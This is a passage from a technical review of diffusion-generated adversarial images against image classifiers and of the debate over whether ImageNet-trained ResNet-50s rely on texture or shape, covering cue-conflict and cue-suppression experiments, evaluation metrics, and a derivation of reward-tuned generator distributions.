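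Five annotators then judged whether two pictures showed the "same item". The comparison covered 780 pictures per method. The methods included NCF, which recolours photographs, and ACA, which changes a diffusion model's latent much as DiffAttack does. CLIP similarity is an automatic score for how alike two pictures are.

| Method | Reached the target class on ResNet-50 | Annotators saw the same item | CLIP similarity |
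|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 1.2% | 18.6% | 0.873 |
| ACA | 6.0% | 28.1% | 0.786 |
| DiffAttack | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.809 |
| Earlier single-image method | 59.2% | 80.4% | 0.858 |
| Concept-based, conservative | 97.8% | 96.5% | 0.828 |
| Concept-based, aggressive | 97.8% | 88.1% | 0.804 |

CLIP ranked NCF first and the annotators ranked it last, so the automatic score was a poor substitute for human judgement. But the annotators' instructions probably explain much of NCF's low score. Annotators had to answer "no" if a clear difference in colour affected recognition of the item, even though an image of a recoloured dog still shows a dog.

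The instructions also told them to answer "yes" if the overall shape closely matched, and didn't mention texture. A mouse-shaped animal with cat-like fur of a similar colour would probably pass as a mouse. Using these instructions to test the DRaFT pictures would assume that shape decides what an animal is, which is part of what is in dispute.

In a more neutral test, raters would answer "What animal is this?" in their own words. They would see tuned pictures mixed with untuned ones from the same starting noise, and they wouldn't know the prompt, unlike the judges in the SD-NAE experiment, who knew it.

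### Holding the shape in place

Human checkers can reject a picture only after it has been made. In *ObjectAdv*, Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead try to stop the object from changing shape. Their method starts from a photograph and makes use of the fact that a diffusion model produces layout and outline first and fine detail last.

ObjectAdv runs the sampler backwards from a photograph to get a noisy latent, then denoises it in two stages. In the first, the classifier has no influence and the prompt names the photograph's true class, which preserves the layout and the object's shape. The settings list only five inversion steps, though, so the photograph itself may supply most of the layout. The attack takes place in the second stage, the last five of 50 steps.

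To find the object, Zhao and colleagues use the cross-attention maps for the words in its name. They average the maps, rescale them and set a mask $M$ to 1 wherever the value exceeds 0.5. For a name like "monarch butterfly", a location counts if it passes for either word. They then combine the attacked latent $z^*$ with the photograph's latent $z$:

$$z^* \leftarrow M \odot z^* + (1 - M) \odot z$$

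This restores the background and leaves only the object open to attack, the reverse of what AdvDiffuser's mask does. Inside the mask, 20 optimization iterations push the classifier away from the correct label. As in DiffAttack, a penalty keeps the self-attention maps close to the photograph's, and another term smooths the boundary between object and background.

In this second stage, the prompt also changes to a similar but wrong class. In one example, the photograph shows a lorikeet and the later prompt names a cockatoo. When Zhao and colleagues used the wrong prompt from the beginning, the bird came out deformed. When they used the right prompt throughout, the picture looked better but didn't fool the classifier.

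ObjectAdv fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.2% of 1,000 photographs, and its pictures had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 26.8, compared with 62.6 for DiffAttack. A faster version that attacks only during the last step had a success rate of 100%. Evidently, an attack can change this classifier's label without redrawing the object. But the result doesn't show that the classifier ignores shape, because a method that can alter only fine detail will find only errors that fine detail can cause. Zhao and colleagues' evidence that the object is preserved consists of example pictures and automatic scores, and they don't report a test with human viewers.

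### Measuring whether the shape survived

One of those scores is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on the mean squared difference (MSE) between the pixels of two pictures:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Zhao and colleagues argue that badly distorted pictures shouldn't count as successes, so they recalculated the success rates using only pictures with a PSNR above 22, which allows a typical difference of up to about 20 brightness levels per pixel. On the ResNet-50, DiffAttack's rate fell from 96.3% to 54.2% and AdvDiff's from 98.8% to 1.2%, while ObjectAdv's fell only from 99.2% to 98.5%. The researchers attribute the other methods' ability to fool many classifiers mainly to distortion.

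Filtering by PSNR isn't a fair test of AdvDiff, because AdvDiff generates images from scratch and they have no reason to match a photograph pixel by pixel. When Zhao and colleagues filtered by Fréchet Inception Distance instead, AdvDiff's success rate was 85.2%. PSNR could also reject a good image of a mouse because its coat had changed from grey to ginger.

Edge similarity comes closer to measuring shape. An edge detector marks where brightness changes sharply in the "before" and "after" pictures, and the score is the share of marks that coincide. This captures local shape, the form of parts and edges within a small region such as an ear. But stripes also have edges, so a mouse that acquired a tabby coat would score badly even if its outline hadn't changed. A small but important change to the ear could also have little effect on the score when the fur contains hundreds of edges.

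Segmentation overlap ignores the stripes. A segmentation network marks all the pixels that belong to the animal, and the score compares the marked regions $A$ and $B$ in the two pictures:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap score measures global shape, the outline and arrangement of the whole object, but it misses everything inside the outline. A mouse's body with a cat's face could score close to 1. The score also drops when an object moves without changing shape. If a square region 100 pixels wide shifts sideways by 10 pixels, the overlap falls to 0.82. Aligning the two regions first would fix this. A harder problem is that the segmentation network may respond to textures such as fur, so changing the texture could change the outline it draws.

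We can't tell from either score which animal the picture shows. Researchers could test this by filling the outline with black and asking people to name the silhouette, then showing other people a patch of the fur and asking which animal it came from. If people call the silhouette a mouse and the fur a cat's, the picture's shape and texture conflict.

### Pictures with features of both animals

A picture that combines features of two classes may have no single right label. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik offer an explanation of why attacks produce such hybrids. They describe an attack as drawing pictures from a product of two distributions:

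$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid \tilde y)\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}})$$

The first factor favours pictures that the classifier assigns to the wrong class $\tilde y$, and the second favours pictures that resemble the original $x_{\text{ori}}$. With cross-entropy as the loss, the first factor is proportional to the classifier's probability for $\tilde y$ raised to the power $c$. Doubling this probability multiplies the factor by 32 at $c = 5$ and by about a million at $c = 20$.

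The samples concentrate where both factors are fairly large. If the classifier has learned what the target class looks like, they will tend to show traces of both classes. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik saw this in handwritten digits. When they altered a 1 with two of the methods they tested, most of the results took on the shape of the target digit. NatADiff is designed to produce this overlap.

Majority votes can hide the ambiguity. Suppose 60% of people would call a picture a mouse and 40% would call it a cat. A vote among five raters would produce "mouse" 68% of the time. In those cases, the researchers would record the classifier's answer of "cat" as a clear error, although 40% of people would agree with it. Reporting how the raters' answers were split would be more informative.

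Pushing an image harder towards the target class makes people more likely to stop seeing the original object. In the experiment by Zhang, Ding and colleagues, choosing the samples with the highest target probability instead of the lowest reduced the annotators' agreement from 96.5% to 88.1%. It also made the pictures more effective on other networks, and the share for which ResNet-152 had the target class among its top 100 guesses rose from 35.1% to 54.1%. Elsayed and colleagues point to a similar pattern in earlier work, where an image of a cat altered to be classified as a computer from many angles developed computer-like features. The pictures that fool the most classifiers may therefore also be the ones in which people are least likely to see the original object.

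A hard target can also damage the picture. Zhang, Ding and colleagues describe DiffAttack pictures in which a border collie lost its fur detail and got another animal's eyes, and a chow chow lost its forelegs. DiffAttack reached the target class in 84.2% of cases, but this figure alone overstates its success because the annotators accepted 75.8%. Both conditions held in somewhere between 60% and 76% of cases.

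Damaging the image inflates the attack's success rate most easily when any wrong label counts as a success. If the attack must produce a specific label, such as "cat", random damage will rarely produce it, but an optimizer can search for damage that does.

### Small perturbations can influence people too

Even the human label isn't completely fixed. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether pixel-level perturbations affect people who see a picture only briefly. They optimized the perturbations against ten networks at once, after adding a layer to the front of each network that imitates the blurring of the human eye. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 32 out of 255 brightness levels, four times the limit Dai and colleagues used for their pixel-level attacks. They were visible on the screen, but too weak to change the class a person with unlimited time would choose.

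The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. To check that the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also flipped the perturbations upside down before adding them to the photographs. Another condition tested whether a perturbation could steer the choice when neither answer was correct. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog.

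They found that perturbations that work across many networks also influence people's choices under these conditions. Someone who looks at the mouse for several seconds may not be fooled in the same way. But a rater who hurries through hundreds of pictures may be more easily influenced than one who looks carefully, so any report of a label check should include viewing time.

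## Do cat-like textures on a mouse-shaped animal show that the classifier relies on texture?

If people see a mouse in a tuned picture, and tests have ruled out a hidden perturbation, then the visible change to the animal caused the "cat" label. Clark and colleagues conclude more generally that the ResNet-50 is texture-biased, citing a 2018 experiment that reported texture bias in the same architecture. Their interpretation of the pictures therefore depends partly on how sound that experiment was, and other researchers have since criticised it.

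### The cue-conflict experiment

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether texture matters more to convolutional networks than an object's overall shape. Many researchers used to assume that these networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, but earlier work had given reasons to suspect that texture matters more. Networks could still recognise pictures with scrambled parts, but they did badly on sketches, which have outlines and no texture. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches and can't learn how they are arranged, had the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70% of the time, even with patches of only 9 by 9 pixels.

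In ordinary photographs, texture and shape nearly always indicate the same class, so Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which the two conflict. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 texture images, all from 16 everyday categories such as cat, bear, elephant, bottle and clock. The texture images for animals were typically close-ups of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so for these they used pictures of many copies together, such as rows of bottles. They kept only images that a ResNet-50 and three other networks all classified correctly.

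They then combined pairs of images with neural style transfer. An optimizer adjusts a picture until a pretrained network responds to it in two ways at once. To preserve the layout, the responses at each location have to match those for the object photograph. To copy the texture, the correlations between responses have to match those for the texture image. If $F_i(p)$ is the response of filter $i$ at location $p$, the correlation between filters $i$ and $j$ is

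$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

The sum runs over all locations, so it records which features occur together but not where. One resulting image shows a cat covered in elephant skin, and the ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these pictures and left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped the ImageNet labels to the 16 categories, so any breed of cat counted as "cat". Shape bias is the share of shape choices among the answers that matched either cue:

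$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for the ResNet-50. The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

This ratio ignores every answer that matched neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the separate rates for a ResNet-50 that they trained themselves. It chose the shape's category for 11.7% of the pictures, the texture's for 48.4%, and neither for 39.9%. Its shape bias was therefore 19.5%. The model chose the texture's category about four times as often as the shape's, but for slightly less than half of all the pictures.

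Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether the architecture makes texture bias unavoidable. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. A BagNet with 9-by-9 patches got only 10% on them, which shows that small patches no longer held enough information. The researchers concluded that the bias comes from the ImageNet photographs, in which texture is often enough to identify the class, not from the network's design.

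### The effect of training

Hermann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained networks to name either the shape or the texture in pictures where the two differ. In the best-controlled version, each picture showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, so the two tasks were equally hard in principle. ResNet-50 and an older network, AlexNet, learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

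Hermann and colleagues then looked for the cause of the bias in ordinary ImageNet training. One factor was random cropping. The standard recipe trains the network on random pieces of each photograph, some only 8% of its area, and small pieces often cut off the object's outline. When they used centre crops instead, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining larger random crops with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.6% to 71.1%. Changing the architecture or the training objective had much smaller effects.

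Clark and colleagues proposed their method as a way to study a classifier's inductive biases. But a ResNet-50's shape bias can range from about 20% to 81%, depending on its training images and how those images are processed. Clark and colleagues say that their ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, but they don't describe the training recipe. Even if their reading of the pictures is right, it applies to that trained network and not to ResNet-50s in general.

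It's also unclear how well shape bias indicates a classifier's quality. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cite a 2024 study by Gavrikov and Keuper, which found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts generalisation (how well a classifier copes with new kinds of images). Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that even the direction of the relationship between shape bias and ordinary ImageNet accuracy depends on which networks one compares. The more accurate networks had a lower shape bias in the cue-conflict test among ResNet-50s with different training, but a higher one among different architectures with similar training.

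### Three objections to cue conflict

Burgert and colleagues argue that the test itself exaggerates the difference between networks and people. They have three objections to its design.

The first objection is that the texture images contain more than texture. A picture of many clocks also contains dials and hands. Style transfer discards the position of these features but can preserve the features themselves, so a network that classifies the image as a clock may be responding to a small round dial. Kim and colleagues found some evidence of this. Across many networks, the classes whose transferred textures were easier to recognise also tended to be easier to recognise from outlines, which shouldn't happen if the textures contained no shape. The objection is weaker for the cat-textured mouse, because the texture images for animals mostly showed skin or fur.

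The second objection is that style transfer covers the whole picture with the texture, including the background, while the object's shape appears only once. This gives texture an advantage because a ResNet-50 averages its responses over the picture before it chooses a label. Geirhos and colleagues had already tried a control in which they cut object silhouettes out of texture images and placed them on white, so that the texture filled only the object. The networks' texture bias was weaker in these pictures, as the objection predicts, but Geirhos and colleagues consider this version harder to interpret because it separates shape and texture less clearly. The objection doesn't apply to Clark and colleagues' pictures if tuning changed only the mouse's coat.

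Third, people answered by clicking on icons, which show outlines and may have drawn their attention to shape. When Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore shape and pick the texture, they still favoured shape to a substantial degree, but they used the same icons, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of the icons. The textures may also have been hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in the same set of pictures, and their answers were right 78% of the time for shape but only 42% for texture. Both problems affect the 95.9% for people but not the ResNet-50's 22.1%.

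### Bias and reliance

Burgert and colleagues also object to the question that cue conflict asks. Bias describes which cue wins when two cues disagree. Feature reliance describes how much accuracy a classifier loses without a cue:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the cue suppressed}}{\text{accuracy on the original pictures}}$$

A classifier can follow texture every time texture and shape conflict, yet not rely on texture to label ordinary photographs. Suppose matching fur adds 3 points to a class's score, matching local shape adds 2, and the highest score determines the label. A photograph of a tabby gives "cat" 5 points. If we smooth away the fur, "cat" still has 2 points and every other class has none, so the label stays correct. This classifier therefore doesn't rely on fur to label tabbies. But if we put tabby fur on a hamster, "cat" gets 3 points and "hamster" gets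 2, so the classifier labels the animal "cat".

The same classifier could also depend heavily on local shape. Dogs, bears and cats can all have plain brown fur, which would give each of them 3 points. Without local shape to break the tie, the classifier would have to guess. It would still label an image with a dog's shape and an elephant's skin as an elephant. A classifier can therefore have a strong texture bias and still depend more on local shape than on texture.

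### What happens when a cue is missing

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and altered them in four ways. They suppressed global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which are about 75 pixels wide in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. They suppressed local shape the same way with a 6-by-6 grid, which makes the pieces about 37 pixels wide. They suppressed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

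For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel $p$ with a weighted average of its neighbours $q$. The weight is

$$w(p,q) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2} - \frac{\|I_p - I_q\|^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the colour, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$ control how quickly the weight falls with distance and with colour difference. Individual hairs blend together because they differ little in colour, while the edge of a dark ear against a bright wall stays fairly sharp because the colour difference is large.

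Twenty people each saw every photograph once for 200 milliseconds, either in its original form or in one of the altered versions. They chose from a list of category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The networks classified the same pictures. Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes in each category and counted a network's answer as correct only if the right category's total was above 0.5.

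The table shows the share of original accuracy that people and three of the networks kept. The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but had longer and more varied training. CLIP here is an image classifier built on a network that learned to match pictures with captions.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
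| Standard ResNet-50 | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| Modern ResNet-50 | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy without texture and 72% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict results may have reflected this dependence rather than an inherent texture bias. Without local shape, the modern ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much accuracy as the standard one, so training again makes a large difference. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

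The two papers' conclusions are closer than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrast local texture with *global* shape, and their definition of texture explicitly includes small shapes, such as the individual bottles in a row. Much of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape could therefore count as texture under the earlier paper's definition. In both accounts, small regions of the picture largely determine the label a standard ResNet-50 gives it. They differ on whether the important information in those regions is a repeating pattern or the shape of particular parts.

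### How strong is the evidence for local shape?

The biggest problem with comparing 80% and 28% is that Burgert and colleagues removed much more shape than texture from the ResNet-50's images. They checked their methods on 800 ImageNet photographs by measuring fine detail and edges before and after. With nearly the same settings as in the main experiment, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the shape.

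As a rough correction, if accuracy fell in proportion to the texture removed, taking away 82% of the texture would leave about 65% of the accuracy. That is still far above 28%, but we have no particular reason to expect a proportional fall, and the last remaining texture might matter more than the first half. Burgert and colleagues report similar patterns in separate tests with Gaussian blur, which removes more texture but also more shape.

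Shuffling also adds a straight artificial edge wherever two unrelated pieces meet, and these edges may confuse a network by themselves. Burgert and colleagues tested this by copying only the grid lines from a shuffled picture onto the original.

| Network | Grid | Accuracy kept with grid lines only | Accuracy kept with shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 4 by 4 | 81% | 55% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 8 by 8 | 54% | 7% |
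| Modern ResNet-50 | 8 by 8 | 55% | 34% |

For the standard ResNet-50, grid lines alone produced 40% to 50% of the loss. For the modern one, they produced about two thirds of it with the finer grid. The lines also interrupt real contours, so some of this loss comes from damage to shape. Burgert and colleagues are right that artificial edges can't explain the whole effect, but the edges could explain a large part of it. The texture measure is capped at 100%, so it doesn't register added detail and can't reveal the problem.

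The choice of photographs also matters. Burgert and colleagues mostly used the ones that a pretrained ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence. These probably contain plenty of evidence for the right class, so a network can lose one cue and still classify them correctly. When they repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape mattered more in 88% of the classes, so its overall lead over texture doesn't depend on the selection. But removing texture now reduced accuracy by 38%, compared with 20% in the first test. Part of this increase probably comes from the finer labels, since telling two breeds apart can depend on the coat. The larger test is more relevant to the mouse because Clark and colleagues' classifier also chose from 1,000 labels.

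Burgert and colleagues also trained the standard ResNet-50 themselves, apparently on crops that covered at least 30% of each photograph instead of the usual minimum of 8%. Hermann and colleagues found that texture bias falls as the minimum crop gets larger. The network in the suppression test may therefore have been less biased towards texture than the one Geirhos and colleagues tested, and perhaps less than Clark and colleagues' classifier.

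Two other details make little difference. If the highest-scoring category counts as the answer, with no 0.5 threshold, the standard ResNet-50's figures rise to 84% without texture and 36% without local shape. One appendix table labels the main figures as plain accuracies, not shares of the original accuracy. If that label is right, the shares would be 83% and 29%.

Together, these results are good evidence that a standard ResNet-50 can recognise most objects with much of their texture gone. The evidence that it depends on local shape much more than on texture is weaker, because the two tests weren't equally severe.

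### A new measure from 2026

Kim and colleagues avoided both conflict and suppression by showing one cue at a time. Their shape pictures contained only white contours on a black background, including contours inside the object. They made the texture pictures by cutting patches from inside an object and rearranging them. They used ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as the hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as the strawberry and the cheetah, with 300 source photographs for each.

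They score a network by where the right label comes in its ranking of all the classes. If the right label has rank $r_i$ for picture $i$, the sensitivity to a cue is the average of $1/r_i$ over the $N$ pictures with that cue:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A first place counts 1, a second place 0.5 and a hundredth place 0.01. Texture preference is $S_{\text{texture}} / (S_{\text{texture}} + S_{\text{shape}})$. For a standard ResNet-50 it was 0.49, almost balanced, while the cue-conflict pictures gave 0.77.

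Separate sensitivities are more informative than a single ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. But the value of 0.49 doesn't refute the cue-conflict result. No picture in the new set contains two competing cues, so the value doesn't show which one would determine the network's answer. It reflects how well a network recognises an object from a single cue, which depends on the chosen classes. Kim and colleagues picked classes with especially distinctive shapes or textures, and they report that results became mixed when they included less distinctive ones.

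Kim and colleagues also tested Burgert and colleagues' measure on ResNet-50s trained in different ways. For three networks whose training was meant to encourage the use of shape, the measure indicated a shift towards texture. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure of the measure, but that assumes the training worked as intended. They judged their own measure by the same assumption. The test was also small, with only three such networks.

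### Fur, or eyes, ears and whiskers?

Clark and colleagues write that the tuned pictures "incorporate cat-like textures" and that the animals' shapes stayed "mostly unchanged", but they don't discuss eyes, ears or whiskers separately. A mouse could keep its outline and posture while its pupils become slits and its ears become pointed, and someone comparing the pictures might well describe it as a mouse with a cat-like surface. If the classifier responds mainly to parts such as the eyes and ears, the pictures would support Burgert and colleagues' account instead of the texture account.

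Some features are hard to classify as either texture or shape. A tabby's stripes form a repeating pattern, but each stripe is also a contour, and the stripes on the forehead have a characteristic arrangement. A test should therefore treat stripes separately from plain fur.

Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by altering the tuned pictures and checking whether the classifier still labels them as cats. The predictions below assume that only one of the two changes caused the label.

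| Change to the tuned picture | If the fur pattern caused the label | If local parts caused the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle pieces larger than the eyes and ears | "Cat" mostly survives | "Cat" mostly survives, except where a cut runs through a part |
| Shuffle pieces smaller than the eyes and ears | "Cat" survives while the pieces still show the pattern | "Cat" disappears |
| Smooth the fur and leave strong edges | "Cat" disappears, unless bold stripes remain | "Cat" survives |
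| Put back the original mouse's eyes, ears and whiskers | "Cat" survives | "Cat" disappears |

When the animal is small in the picture, shuffling pieces of the image is a poor way to tell whether texture or local shape caused the cat label. If a mouse's head is 75 pixels wide, an eye might be 10 to 15 pixels across. The 37-pixel pieces that Burgert and colleagues used to suppress local shape could then contain the whole eye, so the cat label might survive even if the eye had caused it. Much smaller pieces would cut up the eye, but they could also break up a striped coat.

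Replacing the parts is more precise. The tuned and untuned generators produce pictures with similar outlines from the same starting noise, so researchers could copy the eyes and ears from the untuned picture onto the tuned one, leaving the cat-like fur. They could also put only the cat-like eyes and ears on the untuned mouse. If neither the fur nor the parts alone produce the cat label, the classifier is probably combining them.

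As in the tests for hidden perturbations, the untuned picture serves as a control. Let $x$ be the untuned picture, $x'$ the tuned one, $m$ the alteration and $s$ the logarithm of the total probability that the classifier gives to cats. The share of the tuning effect that survives the alteration is

$$\rho = \frac{s(m(x')) - s(m(x))}{s(x') - s(x)}$$

For example, suppose tuning raises $s$ from $-4.6$ to $-0.1$, an increase of 4.5. After smoothing, the two pictures score $-4.8$ and $-4.0$. The difference is now 0.8, so only 18% of the effect has survived, and smoothing has removed most of what made the mouse look like a cat to the classifier. If replacing the eyes and ears leaves 90% of the effect in place, local parts can't have contributed much. (The smoothing result would count as evidence for fur only if the label also survives the tests for hidden perturbations.)

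### What the pictures could measure

A mouse with cat-like fur is a kind of cue-conflict picture, so it can provide some evidence of the classifier's bias. But these pictures can't show whether the classifier relies on texture, even if the fur caused every label, because no cue has been removed from them.

These images are also an unusual test of bias, because Clark and colleagues tuned the generator towards the answer they wanted. Geirhos and colleagues used the networks to check that the source images were recognisable, but they didn't adjust the combined pictures to get a particular answer. They counted how often the networks' answers matched the shape and how often they matched the texture. In Clark and colleagues' test, a high success rate would show that the optimizer had found enough evidence for "cat". It might also have done so against a classifier with a strong shape bias, by adding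 more of the same texture. The strength of the cat-like features needed to change the label is therefore more informative than the final label.

Researchers could measure this strength with LoRA scaling. They would generate the same picture many times while increasing the multiplier on the added matrices from 0 to 1, and note where the label changes. A classifier with a stronger texture bias should change its answer earlier, when the fur is only slightly cat-like. To compare two classifiers, researchers would have to show both the same series of pictures. "Bear" and "dog" are better prompts for this than "mouse" because ImageNet has no class for mice, so a mouse prompt would always give zero correct shape choices in the formula for shape bias.

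To measure how much the classifier relies on texture, researchers would have to use photographs of real cats. If the tuned pictures suggest that fur matters, they could smooth the fur in those photographs and count how many the ResNet-50 no longer recognises. Burgert and colleagues have already run this kind of test on their own ResNet-50 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the five domestic cats. Their paper gives the overall distribution and names some unusual classes, such as the zebra and the Chesapeake Bay retriever, but doesn't name any of the domestic cats.

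## How much of the pattern comes from the generator?

In the DRaFT experiment, the ResNet-50 sets the reward, but it can only score the pictures Stable Diffusion generates, and Stable Diffusion generates some kinds of mouse picture far more often than others. That imbalance alone could explain why tuning changed the fur and not the body. A simple model of tuning shows how large the effect can be.

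### Multiplying the prior by the reward

Suppose the objective rewards pictures that the classifier $f$ labels "cat", and also penalises the generator for departing from its original behaviour. Let $p_0$ be the generator prior for a prompt, $p$ the distribution of pictures after tuning, and $p_f(\text{cat} \mid x)$ the probability that the classifier gives to "cat" for picture $x$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the objective is

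$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\log p_f(\text{cat} \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right]$$

The second average is the KL divergence of $p$ from $p_0$. It is zero if tuning has changed nothing, and large if the tuned generator often makes pictures that the original almost never made. We can put both terms under one logarithm:

$$J(p) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)\,p_f(\text{cat} \mid x)^{1/\beta}}\right]$$

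The denominator isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to one. Dividing it by their sum, $Z$, turns it into one:

$$p^*(x \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{p_0(x \mid \text{prompt})\;p_f(\text{cat} \mid x)^{1/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when $p = p^*$. The ideal tuned generator therefore makes each picture with probability proportional to its prior probability times a power of the classifier's probability for "cat".

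This is a standard result. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives the same derivation for any reward, and *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) derives the result with Lagrange multipliers. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) applies it when the reward is the log-probability of a class. If $\beta = 1$, the formula is Bayes' rule, with the generator as the prior and the classifier as the likelihood. A smaller $\beta$ gives the classifier more influence.

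### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, every picture for the prompt "mouse" shows an animal with the shape of a mouse or a cat and the texture of a mouse or a cat, which gives four groups. The numbers in the first two columns below are made up. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exponent $1/\beta$ is 2, so we multiply each prior probability by the square of the classifier's probability and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

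| Picture | Prior | Classifier's probability of "cat" | Prior × probability² | Share after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse shape, mouse texture | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.000097 | 2.9% |
| Mouse shape, cat texture | 0.029 | 0.30 | 0.002610 | 78.2% |
| Cat shape, mouse texture | 0.0005 | 0.60 | 0.000180 | 5.4% |
| Cat shape, cat texture | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.000451 | 13.5% |

The classifier gives cat shape alone twice the probability that it gives cat texture alone. The tuned generator still makes mouse-shaped animals with cat texture about 78% of the time, because the untuned generator made cat-textured mice 58 times as often as mouse-textured cats. Its pictures would therefore probably mislead a viewer into thinking that the classifier relies on texture.

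If the prior had made these two hybrids equally common, at 0.01475 each, the result would be reversed. The same classifier and $\beta$ would produce cat shapes with mouse texture 74% of the time and mouse shapes with cat texture 18% of the time.

We can also keep the original prior and swap the classifier's preferences, so that cat texture alone gets 0.60 and cat shape alone gets 0.30. The tuned generator then makes cat-textured mice 95% of the time instead of 78%. A single picture of a cat-textured mouse is therefore weak evidence of texture bias, since it is only about 1.2 times as likely with the classifier that prefers texture as with the one that prefers shape. A large sample could distinguish the two rates, but only if we knew the prior well enough to predict them.

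The strength of the penalty matters too. These are the shares for the original example at different values of $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Mouse shape, mouse texture | Mouse shape, cat texture | Cat shape, mouse texture | Cat shape, cat texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6% | 45.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 78.2% | 5.4% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | Under 0.1% | 33.2% | 9.2% | 57.6% |
| 0.1 | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |

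Cat-textured mice are most common at a moderate penalty. When the penalty is weak, the generator mostly makes ordinary cats, which the classifier labels correctly. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) describes the same limit more generally, showing that the distribution concentrates on the pictures with the highest reward as the penalty approaches zero. In practice, these may be unrealistic pictures that the four groups leave out, rather than cats.

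### How well does the formula describe DRaFT?

Clark and colleagues don't report a KL penalty in the cat experiment. Without one, the best possible generator would make only the pictures with the highest cat probability, however rare they were in the prior. The prior can still influence the result, because a short training run may stop well before the generator reaches that optimum.

Weight decay also keeps the model close to its prior, but its effect is probably weak. In the usual version of the optimizer that Clark and colleagues used, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay rate. With their settings, this is 0.004% per step, or about 8% over the whole run. They say the decay improved results slightly but wasn't critical. The short run therefore probably does more than the decay to keep the model close to its prior.

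Neither is equivalent to a KL penalty, which depends on how improbable the new pictures were under the original model. Weight decay depends instead on the size of the added matrices. A small change to the weights could make a once-rare picture common, and a larger one could leave the pictures almost unchanged.

In the usual form of diffusion tuning, even a KL penalty wouldn't produce exactly $p^*$, because the starting noise biases the result (*Adjoint Matching*, 2024). Tuning can change which picture the model makes from a given noise, but the sampler still draws every noise as often as before. If some noises nearly always lead to an ordinary mouse, the ideal generator would use them less often, but the tuned one can't. *Adjoint Matching* shows that a particular noise schedule during tuning removes this bias.

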